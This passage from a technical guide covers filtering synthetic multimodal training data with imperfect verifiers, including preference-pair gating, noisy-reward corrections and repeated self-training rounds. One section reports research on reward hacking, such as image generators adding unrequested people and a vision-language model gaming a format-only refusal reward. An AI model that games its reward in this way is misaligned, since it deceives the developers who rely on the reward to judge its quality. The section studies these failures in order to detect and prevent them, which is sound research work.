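| Learner | Verifier | Before training | All pairs | Filtered pairs | Correct preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 51.7 |
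| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| Average change | | | −1.42 | +0.98 | +0.80 |

The average loss equals about three of the 200 questions. If a learner's result changed on 30 questions during training, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy would be about 5 points. Averaging over six combinations reduces this margin less than averaging six independent results would, because all six use the same questions and each learner and verifier appears more than once. The held-out results in the table are also from single runs. Lin repeated the Qwen3-VL-4B runs with three random seeds. Held-out accuracy was 51.4% before training and, after training on all pairs, averaged 50.5%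 for one verifier and 51.5% for the other.

The evidence that accuracy on MMMU did not improve is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fell. For the combination tested on both benchmarks, held-out accuracy rose by 8.0 points on MathVista and fell by 0.8 points on MMMU, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. On visual questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, accuracy similarly rose by 5.1 points on the training prompts but fell by 1.2 points on 300 held-out questions. A verifier's training signal may therefore fail on a new task, as a confidence correction may.

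Verifier errors were only part of the problem on MMMU. Training on correct preferences raised accuracy by 6.67 points on the training prompts but by only 0.80 points on held-out data. With this method and these prompts, even a perfect verifier would have improved held-out accuracy only slightly.

### Fidelity, transferability and the safe-transfer margin

Lin separates the verifier's contribution to the failure from the training data's by comparing three update directions:

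- g_V, the update from the verifier's pairs;
- g_P, the update from correct preferences on the training prompts;
- g_Q, the update from correct preferences on held-out data.

Gradient fidelity, F, is the cosine of the angle between g_V and g_P. It is 1 if the verifier's pairs push the learner in exactly the right direction for the training prompts, 0 if the two directions are at right angles, and negative if they oppose each other. Gradient transferability, T, is the cosine of the angle between g_P and g_Q. It measures how closely the right direction for the training prompts matches the right direction for new questions, so it doesn't depend on the verifier's judgments.

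The angle between g_V and g_Q can't exceed the sum of the other two angles. If that sum is below 90 degrees, the verifier's update must point at least partly in the direction that helps on held-out data. The safe-transfer margin is the distance from this limit:

margin = 90° − arccos F − arccos T

In the MathVista experiment, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78. These cosines correspond to angles of 40.5 and 38.7 degrees, which leaves a margin of about 10.7 degrees. With these values, the cosine between the verifier's update and the held-out direction could be as low as 0.19. Lin measured 0.61, so the margin was very cautious here.

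A negative margin doesn't predict failure. For Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU, before filtering, F was 0.38, T was 0.31, and the margin was −49.6 degrees. The verifier's update pointed away from the held-out direction, with a cosine of −0.13. After filtering, F was 0.66 and the margin was still negative, at −30.6 degrees, but the update pointed toward the held-out direction, with a cosine of +0.22.

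Filtering or a better verifier can raise F, but neither corrects a low T. Correcting that requires training prompts that are more like the questions the learner will face. Random reversals alone would leave the average direction unchanged, so a low F suggests systematic errors. However, F can also be low by chance when there are only a few hundred pairs, or because both responses in some pairs are wrong.

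F can also change as the learner trains. Without filtering, F fell from 0.38 to 0.24 in the same MMMU run, and the cosine with the held-out direction fell from −0.13 to −0.22. With filtering, the cosine fell from 0.22 to 0.14.

These measurements describe a small step, and they don't predict accuracy well. The combination with a T of 0.31, in the last row of the table, had a positive cosine, but correct preferences lowered its held-out accuracy from 53.3% to 51.3%. Filtering also restored a positive cosine, yet accuracy still ended 2.3 points below where it started. Calculating F and T requires correct answers for both sets of questions, and a developer who has those can measure held-out accuracy directly, so F and T are mainly useful for finding out why accuracy fell.

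### Keeping pairs by confidence in the preferred response

A common way to filter preference pairs is to keep those with a large gap between the two responses' scores. Lin's remedy, asymmetric acceptance gating, instead keeps pairs whose preferred response has a high score, regardless of the rejected response's score.

Suppose a verifier gives the two responses in one pair probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 of being right, and those in another pair 0.55 and 0.05. A rule based on the gap would rank the second pair higher, because its gap is 0.50 and the first pair's is 0.15. But by the verifier's estimate, the preferred response in the second pair is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Lin's rule keeps the first pair, but its weakness is that the rejected response in that pair is probably right too, and training will make the model less likely to produce it.

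Lin proves that a developer who keeps a fixed share of pairs gets the highest precision by keeping those whose preferred response is most likely to be right. When the share is fixed, only the verifier's ranking of the preferred responses has to be right. Lin's main experiments instead used a fixed threshold of 0.9.

For Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMMU, 230 pairs were eligible for training. The table shows how different thresholds affected these pairs in one run.

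| Threshold | Pairs kept | Preferred response right | Reversal rate | Gain on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 40.9% | 12.0% | +2.0 points |
| 0.50 | 132 | 60.6% | 4.5% | +10.7 points |
| 0.70 | 125 | 62.4% | 4.5% | +10.8 points |
| 0.90 | 121 | 63.6% | 4.6% | +10.0 points |
| 0.99 | 119 | 63.9% | 4.7% | +7.8 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the lowest threshold, which removes 98 pairs in which even the highest-scoring of the four responses scored below 0.5. The percentages imply that the preferred response was right in only 14 of these pairs. The method without filtering trained on them because it prefers the highest-scoring response, however low its score.

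Raising the threshold changes little because nearly all the remaining scores are extreme. The verifier scored 119 preferred responses at 0.99 or higher, but only 76 were correct.

Reversals were a minority of the errors. In the unfiltered set, 136 preferred responses were wrong, but a reversal rate of 12% amounts to at most about 28 of the 230 pairs. In the rest of the 136, both responses were wrong. One reason is that the learner produced at least one right answer for only 58% of the prompts, so the verifier had no right answer to pick for the others. A developer can sometimes reduce this kind of error by collecting more responses to each prompt, without changing the verifier.

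Lin compared the confidence rule with the gap rule on a broader pool that includes pairs not eligible for training, so the percentages below are not comparable with those above. They measure how often the preferred response was right for the same learner and verifier.

| Share of the broader pool kept | Highest confidence | Largest score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 52% |
| 80% | 63% | 51% |
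| 60% | 81% | 49% |
| 40% | 87% | 47% |

Selecting by the gap was worse than keeping everything. The same happened on MathVista and for Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where keeping the 40% selected by the gap lowered precision from 54% to 40%.

On held-out MMMU questions, filtering beat training on all pairs in all six combinations and raised the average change in accuracy from −1.42 to +0.98 points. Lin reports a p-value of 0.031 from a sign test that assumes the six combinations are independent. They share questions, learners and verifiers, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from six independent combinations. Filtering also led in all six repeated comparisons with Qwen3-VL-4B, by an average of 3.5 points for one verifier and 2.0 for the other. On ScienceQA, filtering turned a 1.2-point drop in held-out accuracy into a 2.3-point gain.

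Lin also tested whether filtering helps only because it leaves fewer pairs. With equal numbers of pairs, random selection gained 6.5 points on MMMU and Lin's filter gained 8.7. On MathVista, random selection gained 4 points and the filter gained 10, while selection by score gap lost 2. An unfiltered set of the same size gained 4.7 points on MMMU, although it should be much like the random selection. That 1.8-point difference may reflect chance variation, in which case the filter's 2.2-point lead over random selection on MMMU is modest.

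Another comparison suggests that removing wrong labels is only part of the explanation. It used Qwen3-VL-4B with Gemini 3.1 Pro and averaged the results of three runs.

| Training | Held-out accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| All pairs | 50.5% |
| All pairs, correct preferences | 51.2% |
| Filtered pairs | 54.0% |
| Filtered pairs, correct preferences | 54.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred responses of the filtered pairs | 53.1% |

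Correcting every preference in the full set added only 0.7 points, whereas filtering without any correct labels added 3.5, so the filter must help partly by choosing more useful prompts, perhaps questions the model can learn to answer. Plain fine-tuning on the accepted responses gave much of the same gain, so a developer may not need the rejected responses. Two versions of DPO designed for unreliable preferences, one of which weights pairs by confidence, reached 52.0% and 52.4%. All of these results come from the same 200 questions, and the highest and lowest scores in the table differ by less than nine questions.

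### Correcting noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning, a developer who knows the verifier's error rates can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use this correction for rewards of 0 or 1:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

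The false-positive rate is ψ and the false-negative rate is 1 − φ, so the denominator is φ − ψ. The formula applies the Rogan–Gladen correction from the section on error rates to one answer instead of a whole pool.

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0. These averages are correct, although individual rewards remain unreliable.

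Standard GRPO cancels this correction because it standardises rewards within each group, so rewards of 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group, then divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation.

Even then, the correction only changes the size of the update. Before correction, the average reward for an answer is

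(φ − ψ) × true reward + ψ

The term ψ is the same for every answer, so subtracting the other answers' average removes it. Random errors therefore scale the signal by φ − ψ, which weakens it without changing its direction. If the verifier has the same error rate ρ on good and bad answers, this factor is 1 − 2ρ, the same as for random preference reversals. The correction restores the signal's original strength but also amplifies the noise.

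Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 20%, the update weights accepted answers by +0.2 and rejected ones by −0.8. The update again points in the correct direction on average, and it avoids dividing by a small number, which would magnify the noise.

Rechecking a random sample of rejected answers with a small language model gives an estimate of the false-negative rate during training. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400. The model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and finds 15 correct, which implies 150 correct answers among all 400. The false-negative rate is then 150/(600 + 150), or 20%. This assumes that all 600 accepted answers are right, which is reasonable when a rule compares final answers in mathematics but not when a model judge assesses an answer about an image.

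All of the main experiments use text-only mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across six tests.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | Small model as judge | Rule plus rechecks | Rechecks plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
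| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction improved on the rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points. For every learner, using the small model as the only judge was worse than using the rule, and it left Llama-3.2-3B worse than before training.

The correction also helped when the errors were not random. In one test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Training without correction lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This improvement is surprisingly large, since in theory the first correction only rescales the update. Both corrected versions also leave out the usual division by the group's standard deviation, which may explain part of the gain. A run that left out the division without correcting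 the rewards would separate the two effects, but the main comparisons don't include one.

Neither formula can remove errors that depend on how an answer is written. Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains whenever the verifier's mistakes correlate with features the learner can change. They cite earlier findings that some model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. If the learner learns to use such a phrase, an average error rate measured beforehand no longer applies.

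### When the learner exploits the reward

A verifier's false-accept rate can rise during reinforcement learning even if the verifier never changes. In an example from the first section, a verifier accepted 5% of items with cropped labels and 50% of items with misread values, for an overall ψ of 20%. A learner that trains against this verifier will soon stop cropping labels, because that rarely earns a reward, but training discourages misread values much less because half of them are accepted. As misread values become a larger share of the learner's errors, ψ moves towards 50%. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's reward rises this way while its actual performance gets worse.

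In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several reward models, including HPS, a predecessor of HPSv3 that predicts which images people prefer. GPT-4o then graded the trained models' images on the WISE benchmark.

| Model and reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
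|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B before training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro-1B with HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro-7B before training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B with HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro-7B with HPS and an object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The small model improved on every measure, but the larger one's images became prettier, less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. A reward model that is good enough for a weak learner can therefore harm a stronger one, as happened with the filtered eigenvalue data.

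Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one with visible defects such as duplicated limbs. The reward model, HPS, scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely more than half. A generator trained on HPS therefore gets almost no penalty for such defects, while vivid colours raise its score. A developer can easily run the same check before training for any fault that matters.

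Combining HPS with a detector that checks for the requested objects improved all three grades for the larger model, but distorted objects still appeared. Hong and colleagues then built a judge specifically for such defects by refining a prompt with about 200 labelled images. It chose the clean image in 80% of the pairs. Using it alongside HPS raised the larger model's realism to 0.66 but somewhat lowered its aesthetic quality.

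Other image generators exploit reward models in similar ways. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator trained on HPSv3 that adds a person when the prompt is only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and still gets a high score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also reports unrequested people, as well as a drift towards anime. In that paper, the training reward and a separate preference score both rose at first, but the separate score later stalled or fell.

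GRPO can make this worse. Suppose four images get rewards of 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives the best image an advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41, the same as if the rewards had been 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The update depends on differences that may be noise or reflect a trivial preference of the reward model. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes a collapse to this effect. Rewards from HPSv2 kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. The paper proposes rewarding each image for how it ranks against the others in its group, and training was more stable with this method.

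The spread of scores may also explain why the more accurate labeller did not produce the better reward signal in *EditScore* (2025). Luo, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4.1's scores for edited images and another on GPT-5's. GPT-5's scores were more accurate (75.5% against 70.5%), but the two reward models were equally accurate. The model trained on GPT-4.1's scores gave more varied rewards, and the editor trained with it did slightly better, scoring 6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 graded the results and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 did. Luo and colleagues attribute the better results to the variance. The differences are small, though, and because GRPO standardises the rewards, a wider spread can help only if it separates good edits from bad ones more clearly.

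Models that answer questions about images can also exploit rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists guessing from the text instead of using the image as a main pattern. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger Qwen3-VL model judged the responses. When the reward checked only the form of the response and favoured refusals, the smallest model's reward rose steadily while the judged quality of its responses fell by about one point out of ten. The judge classified 42.6% of its responses as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% for the largest model, but more than half of the largest model's responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

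A reward that also compared the response with a reference answer reduced the hacking rate to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. Yao and colleagues then rewarded responses for citing visual evidence, which they detected by keyword. This raised the hacking rate at every model size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points, probably because a response can mention the right objects without using the image.

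On chart questions, a model judge checked the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the verifier. The same model also judged the chart evidence and measured the hacking rate, so the learner may have become better at satisfying that judge.

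## Repeating generation and filtering

A developer can run the cycle more than once, using the newly trained model to generate the next batch. Any mistake the model learned from accepted items in one round then appears in the items it generates for the next. The error rates φ and ψ measured on the first batch no longer apply, and the breakdown point can't predict the result of repeated rounds because it covers only one.

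### How the model moves towards the verifier

Yi and colleagues work out the end point for their linear regression model, in which the verifier accepts data points within some radius of its own prediction. A stricter verifier uses a smaller radius. The verifier's centre is the set of parameter values behind its prediction, and the verifier's bias is the distance from that centre to the true values. The learner trains on the accepted points without direct access to the centre.

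Suppose a model outputs a single number. Its outputs scatter around 7, and the verifier accepts only those near 11. The accepted outputs come mostly from the upper part of the scatter, so their average is above 7. The model trains on them, and its next outputs scatter around this higher average. The shift repeats every round until the outputs centre on 11. From then on, the verifier rejects as many outputs above 11 as below it, so the average stays at 11.

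The table gives the speed of this process once the model is close to the centre, calculated from Yi and colleagues' formula for very large batches. When the model is further away, it covers a larger share of the distance in each round.

| Verifier accepts outputs within | Distance to the centre left after each round |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of the centre | 29% |
| 1.4 standard deviations | 50% |
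| 2 standard deviations | 77% |
| 3 standard deviations | 97% |

A strict verifier gets the model to the centre sooner, but the end point is the same in every row. With a stricter verifier, the developer has to generate more items to keep the same number. Without a filter, chance variation in each batch makes the model drift in no consistent direction.

For a model with p parameters, Yi and colleagues prove that

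E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σ_j ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

Here θ_0 is the starting model, θ_k is the model after k rounds, θ_c is the verifier's centre, and E‖…‖² is the average squared distance. ρ is a number between 0 and 1, σ² is the noise in the data, and n_j is the number of accepted items per parameter in round j. The first term is the influence of the starting model, which fades with every round. The second is random variation, which disappears only if n_j keeps growing. If the batch size stays constant, the model keeps fluctuating around the centre.

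The result depends on training each new model only on the latest accepted items. The original real data affects only the starting model, so its influence fades too. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the same assumption in research on model collapse. A developer who keeps real data in the training set will reach a different end point.

### An error that vanishes and returns

In an invented example, not taken from the paper by Yi and colleagues, the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, and the model starts at 7. Each round moves the model half the remaining distance to 11.

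| Round | Model's estimate | Error | Distance from the verifier's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The error falls to zero after two rounds, then rises towards 1. The distance from the verifier's centre shrinks in every round, so the verifier's scores keep rising while the model gets worse. A developer who relies on those scores will see no reason to stop. The time to stop is when accuracy on held-out human labels stops improving, and the developer needs a saved copy of the model from every round to return to the best one.

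The best number of rounds depends on the verifier and the starting model. With a more lenient verifier that closes a quarter of the distance each round, the model gets closest to 10 after five rounds instead of two. A model that starts at 9.5 improves to 10.25 in the first round but moves to about 10.63 in the second, which is farther from 10 than where it started. A model that starts at 10 gets worse immediately.

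The error reaches zero only because 7 and 11 lie on opposite sides of 10. A different small sample of real data might have given a starting value of 13, and that model would move to 12, 11.5 and 11.25 without reaching 10. Averaged over the two starting values, the squared error falls from 9 to 2.5, 1.1 and 0.91, then rises slowly towards 1. It falls at first because the gap between the two models starts at 6 and halves each round, which reduces the variance, but it later rises because their average moves from 10 towards 11, which adds bias.

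The verifier's bias can differ across a multimodal model's skills. The model may still be improving on bar charts in later rounds, after its performance on two-axis charts has peaked. The developer could then stop adding generated two-axis items and continue with the rest.

### Regression, handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues ran 60 rounds of simulated regression, with batches that grew from 100 to 5,500 examples. With a biased verifier, the model converged to the verifier's centre, and it converged faster when the verifier was stricter. With an unbiased verifier, it outperformed a model retrained without a filter. Random inputs and differently shaped acceptance regions gave similar results. These simulations confirm the theory in a setting with one true set of parameters. As Yi and colleagues acknowledge, a complex domain such as language may have no single true model,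 so for a large multimodal model the "centre" is only an analogy.

The second experiment trained a variational autoencoder, a small image generator, on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images, then trained on the 10% that the verifier scored highest for each digit. Selecting within each digit kept the easy digits from crowding out the others.

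Yi and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. With the strongest verifier, FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best. A generator trained on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers, image quality levelled off early or declined, and retraining without a filter severely degraded the images.

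The strongest verifier was trained on 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can transfer information from a verifier trained on more real data to a generator trained on less, but not that a generator can improve without outside information. A developer with 60,000 real images would do better to train on them directly. When the generator also started from all 60,000, filtering prevented collapse but did not improve FID.

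A different measure did reverse, as the theory predicts. In runs of 50 rounds, Yi and colleagues tracked the negative evidence lower bound, a loss that is lower when the model fits held-out real digits better. It improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending near 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real data. FID kept improving in the later rounds. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images per round changed the speed of the early gain but hardly affected the final value. A large image generator could likewise produce sharper-looking pictures while fitting real images less well. But the digits had no captions or questions, so the experiment can't show how mismatches between images and text build up.

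In the third experiment, SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, summarised news articles for 15 rounds. The filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with professional ones. Quality rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the unfiltered model fluctuated around its starting score. This shows that repeated filtering can help a pretrained language model. It provides little evidence about biased verifiers, because the filter had access to the professional summaries and used the same word-overlap measure as the final test. None of the three experiments tests a large multimodal model with an imperfect judge.

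### Selection by reward narrows the output

In the regression model, every round adds fresh random scatter, so variety can't run out. It can when the learner reproduces whatever distribution the filter leaves behind. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this case. The model generates K candidates, and one of them enters the next training set, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. If K is very large, then after t rounds

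share of an output ∝ original share × e^(t × r)

Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of bar charts and two-axis charts, all correct, but bar charts score 0.2 higher. One round raises the share of bar charts from 50% to 55%. The share reaches 88% after 10 rounds and 98% after 20. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K of at least 2, the process converges to the outputs with the highest reward. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the remaining variance of e^r, so it shrinks as the outputs' rewards become more similar. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, their proportions relative to one another stay the same.

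Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their generator produced 50,000 images, and 2,500 of them entered the next training set. One reward deliberately favoured aeroplanes by scoring each image with a classifier's probability that it showed one, and the output collapsed to aeroplanes. A second reward, the classifier's confidence in whichever class it judged most likely, was not meant to favour any class, but the class proportions still became more and more unequal. A filter that keeps the examples with the most confident verdicts could narrow a multimodal dataset in the same way.

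The share of generated images that resembled real ones rose in these runs, but FID got much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the unequal classes. A developer who checked images one at a time would have seen only the improvement.

### When real data prevents the narrowing

If a fixed share m of each round's training data is real, and the learner reproduces its data exactly, no type of output can fall below m times its real frequency. With 20% real data, a chart type that makes up 10% of real charts keeps a share of at least 2%. This minimum prevents complete collapse but still allows a large distortion.

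Ferbach and colleagues also limit how far a favoured type can grow. Their guarantee applies when the filter picks one of K candidates and the share of selected synthetic data is below 1/K. For example, if the filter picks one of four and the synthetic share is 20%, no output can become more than four times as common as in the reference data. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. On CIFAR-10, a mixture with one third synthetic images kept the classes roughly equal while the average reward still rose, although the guarantee would have required a synthetic share below 5% if each selected image was picked from 20 candidates.

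The quality of the real data matters as well as its amount. In the numerical illustration, suppose half the training data in each round is real. If it is fresh data with an average of 10, the model ends at about 10.33 instead of 11. If it is the small original sample that gave the starting value of 7, the model ends at about 8.33. When real data is included, the verifier's strictness also affects the end point, because a stricter verifier counteracts the real data more strongly.

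A small amount of real data may not offset the effects of a badly wrong filter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) mixed real CIFAR-10 images with images an attacker selected to mislead the model. Real data moved the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount did not offset the attack.

These guarantees also assume a fixed reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when users' preferences drift towards what the model already produces. Any output with a large enough initial advantage can then take over completely if there is no real data, but with enough real data the process has the same end point whatever the starting state. The worst-case bound they use implies that the synthetic share must be below one sixth even when selection is very weak,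 and below 1% at a moderate strength (τ = 1 in their formula), though the true threshold is probably less strict. Their analysis concerns people, but a judge retrained on the learner's output could drift in a similar way.

### Repeated rounds in multimodal models

Some multimodal models train on their own questions and answers for several rounds. In *VisPlay* (2025), one part of the system writes questions about unlabelled images and another answers them. Over the rounds, the estimated accuracy of the stored answers (the labels) fell from 72% to 61%, yet the answering model improved from 44% to 49% on the first-round questions. *VisPlay* attributes the fall in label accuracy to harder questions. Such a fall is therefore a warning, but not sufficient reason to stop. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which covers text-only mathematics, label accuracy rose over three rounds.

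Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, found that without controls the generated questions became less valid and narrowed towards mathematics and counting. Their method counts recent questions in six skill categories and gives a bonus for the rarer ones:

bonus = max((average count − count for this skill) / average count, 0)

If the average is 100 questions per skill, a skill with 40 gets a bonus of 0.6 and one with 150 gets none. The method also draws roughly equal numbers of questions from each category for training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 51.2% after 20 steps, 51.7% after 40 and 52.3% after 60. Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 53.4% to 57.4% by the last step. These runs are too short to rule out a later drop in accuracy. The verifier also shares its weights with the model that answers the questions, so it changes as that model trains and is likely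 to make the same mistakes.

A frozen model from outside the loop can slow the decline. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion for ten rounds without a filter. FID ended at 253 with the original captions, 223 when a frozen captioning model wrote new captions in every round, and 313 when the captioning model also trained on the synthetic data. These results come from only 1,000 image-caption pairs, and even the best FID is poor, so they are better evidence that a stable reference helps than that the method is practical.

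### What to monitor each round

Fresh human labels are the only direct check on whether the verifier is making the model less accurate. In each round, people need to label a random sample of both accepted and rejected items, since the new generator makes different errors. The developer should also test every version of the model on the same human-labelled questions, because otherwise a lower score can be due to harder questions rather than a worse model.

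Checks should be frequent enough to catch a fast decline. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) varied how long a speech model trained before it labelled new data. With 50 passes through the data per round, accuracy on held-out emotion labels fell well below the starting model's. On one set of labels for stressed words, the F1 score fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most consistent results.

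Diversity has to be measured separately from correctness. A verifier that accepts 90% of good bar charts and 70% of good two-axis charts will cut the two-axis share from 10% to about 3% in five rounds, even if every item is correct and the learner reproduces the proportions exactly. Counting accepted items by type would reveal this. For images, it also helps to track the spread of their CLIP representations and simple properties such as colour saturation. In the unfiltered Stable Diffusion runs, images matched their captions better over time but became less varied and more saturated, and lost background details. Prompts about occupations also produced more women, and lowering the saturation after each round reversed this shift for most occupations.

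A second verifier that isn't used for selection can show whether the first verifier's rising scores reflect better items. It should stay frozen and make different mistakes from the first. The table shows an invented example with 400 human labels per round. All figures are for generated items before filtering.

| Round | Accepted by the selecting verifier | Accepted by the second verifier | Good according to people | Two-axis charts |
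|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 62% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 74% | 69% | 67% | 8% |
| 3 | 81% | 70% | 68% | 6% |
| 4 | 87% | 66% | 63% | 4% |

The selecting verifier's acceptance rate rises throughout, but the other measures suggest stopping after round 2 or 3. The fall in human ratings from 68% to 63% could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 6.6 points. The second verifier can check many thousands of items, so its four-point fall is much less likely to be chance, although it could reflect that verifier's bias. Together, the two falls are a good reason to pause and label more items. The share of two-axis charts has been shrinking since round 2, so the developer should add real examples of them before generating another batch.

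## Testing whether filtering improved training

A filter can make a dataset more accurate without improving the model trained on it. The errors it removes may have done little harm, or it may have discarded good items that the model needed. To find out whether filtering helped, a developer has to train one copy of the model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then test both.

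### The training sets to compare

The filtered set differs from the full set in both which items it contains and how many, so a fair test needs more than these two training sets, with everything else held constant. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses this design to test AI agents that select data. In one task, the agent chooses only which image-text pairs to keep from a pool of 12.8 million. The pool, training compute, model architecture and tests are fixed.

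Suppose a verifier keeps 66,000 of 100,000 chart questions, as in the section on error rates. The developer trains the same learner five times on each of several sets and gets the following averages, which are invented for this example.

| Training set | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| All 100,000 questions | 61% |
| Random 66,000 | 59% |
| Random 66,000 with the verifier's mix of chart types | 60% |
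| The verifier's 66,000 | 62% |

Training on the full set shows what the developer would get without a filter, and training on the verifier's selection scores one point higher. The random subset is as large as the verifier's selection, so size can't explain the three-point difference between them. If the random subset had also reached 62%, the improvement over the full set would have come from using less data. Comparing against a random subset matters in practice because random selection gave Lin most of the gain that filtering did on MMMU's training prompts.

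The second random subset has as many charts of each type as the verifier's selection. It shows that one of the three points comes from the mix of chart types, which the developer could reproduce by sampling without judging individual answers. The other two come from the verifier's choices within each type.

A human-checked selection shows how much a better verifier could add, but people can't check 66,000 questions, so this comparison has to be smaller. They could check a random 8,000 and keep the good ones, about 4,800. The verifier would accept about 5,280 of the same 8,000. To keep the comparison fair, two other training sets would also have 4,800 questions each, one drawn at random from those the verifier accepted and the other from all 8,000. If the human selection does no better than the set drawn from all 8,000, wrong answers are probably not what limits the learner, at least at this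 size. A more accurate verifier would then help little, as in Lin's MMMU experiment, where correct preferences added less than a point on held-out questions.

### Compute, repeated runs and held-out tests

Using the same compute usually means using the same number of training steps, so the learner sees each item in the smaller set about 1.5 times as often as each item in the full set. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that good web images and captions quickly lose their value when repeated, so with enough compute it becomes better to add new data of lower quality. The developer should therefore test a filter with the planned amount of training, or with at least two smaller amounts that show the trend.

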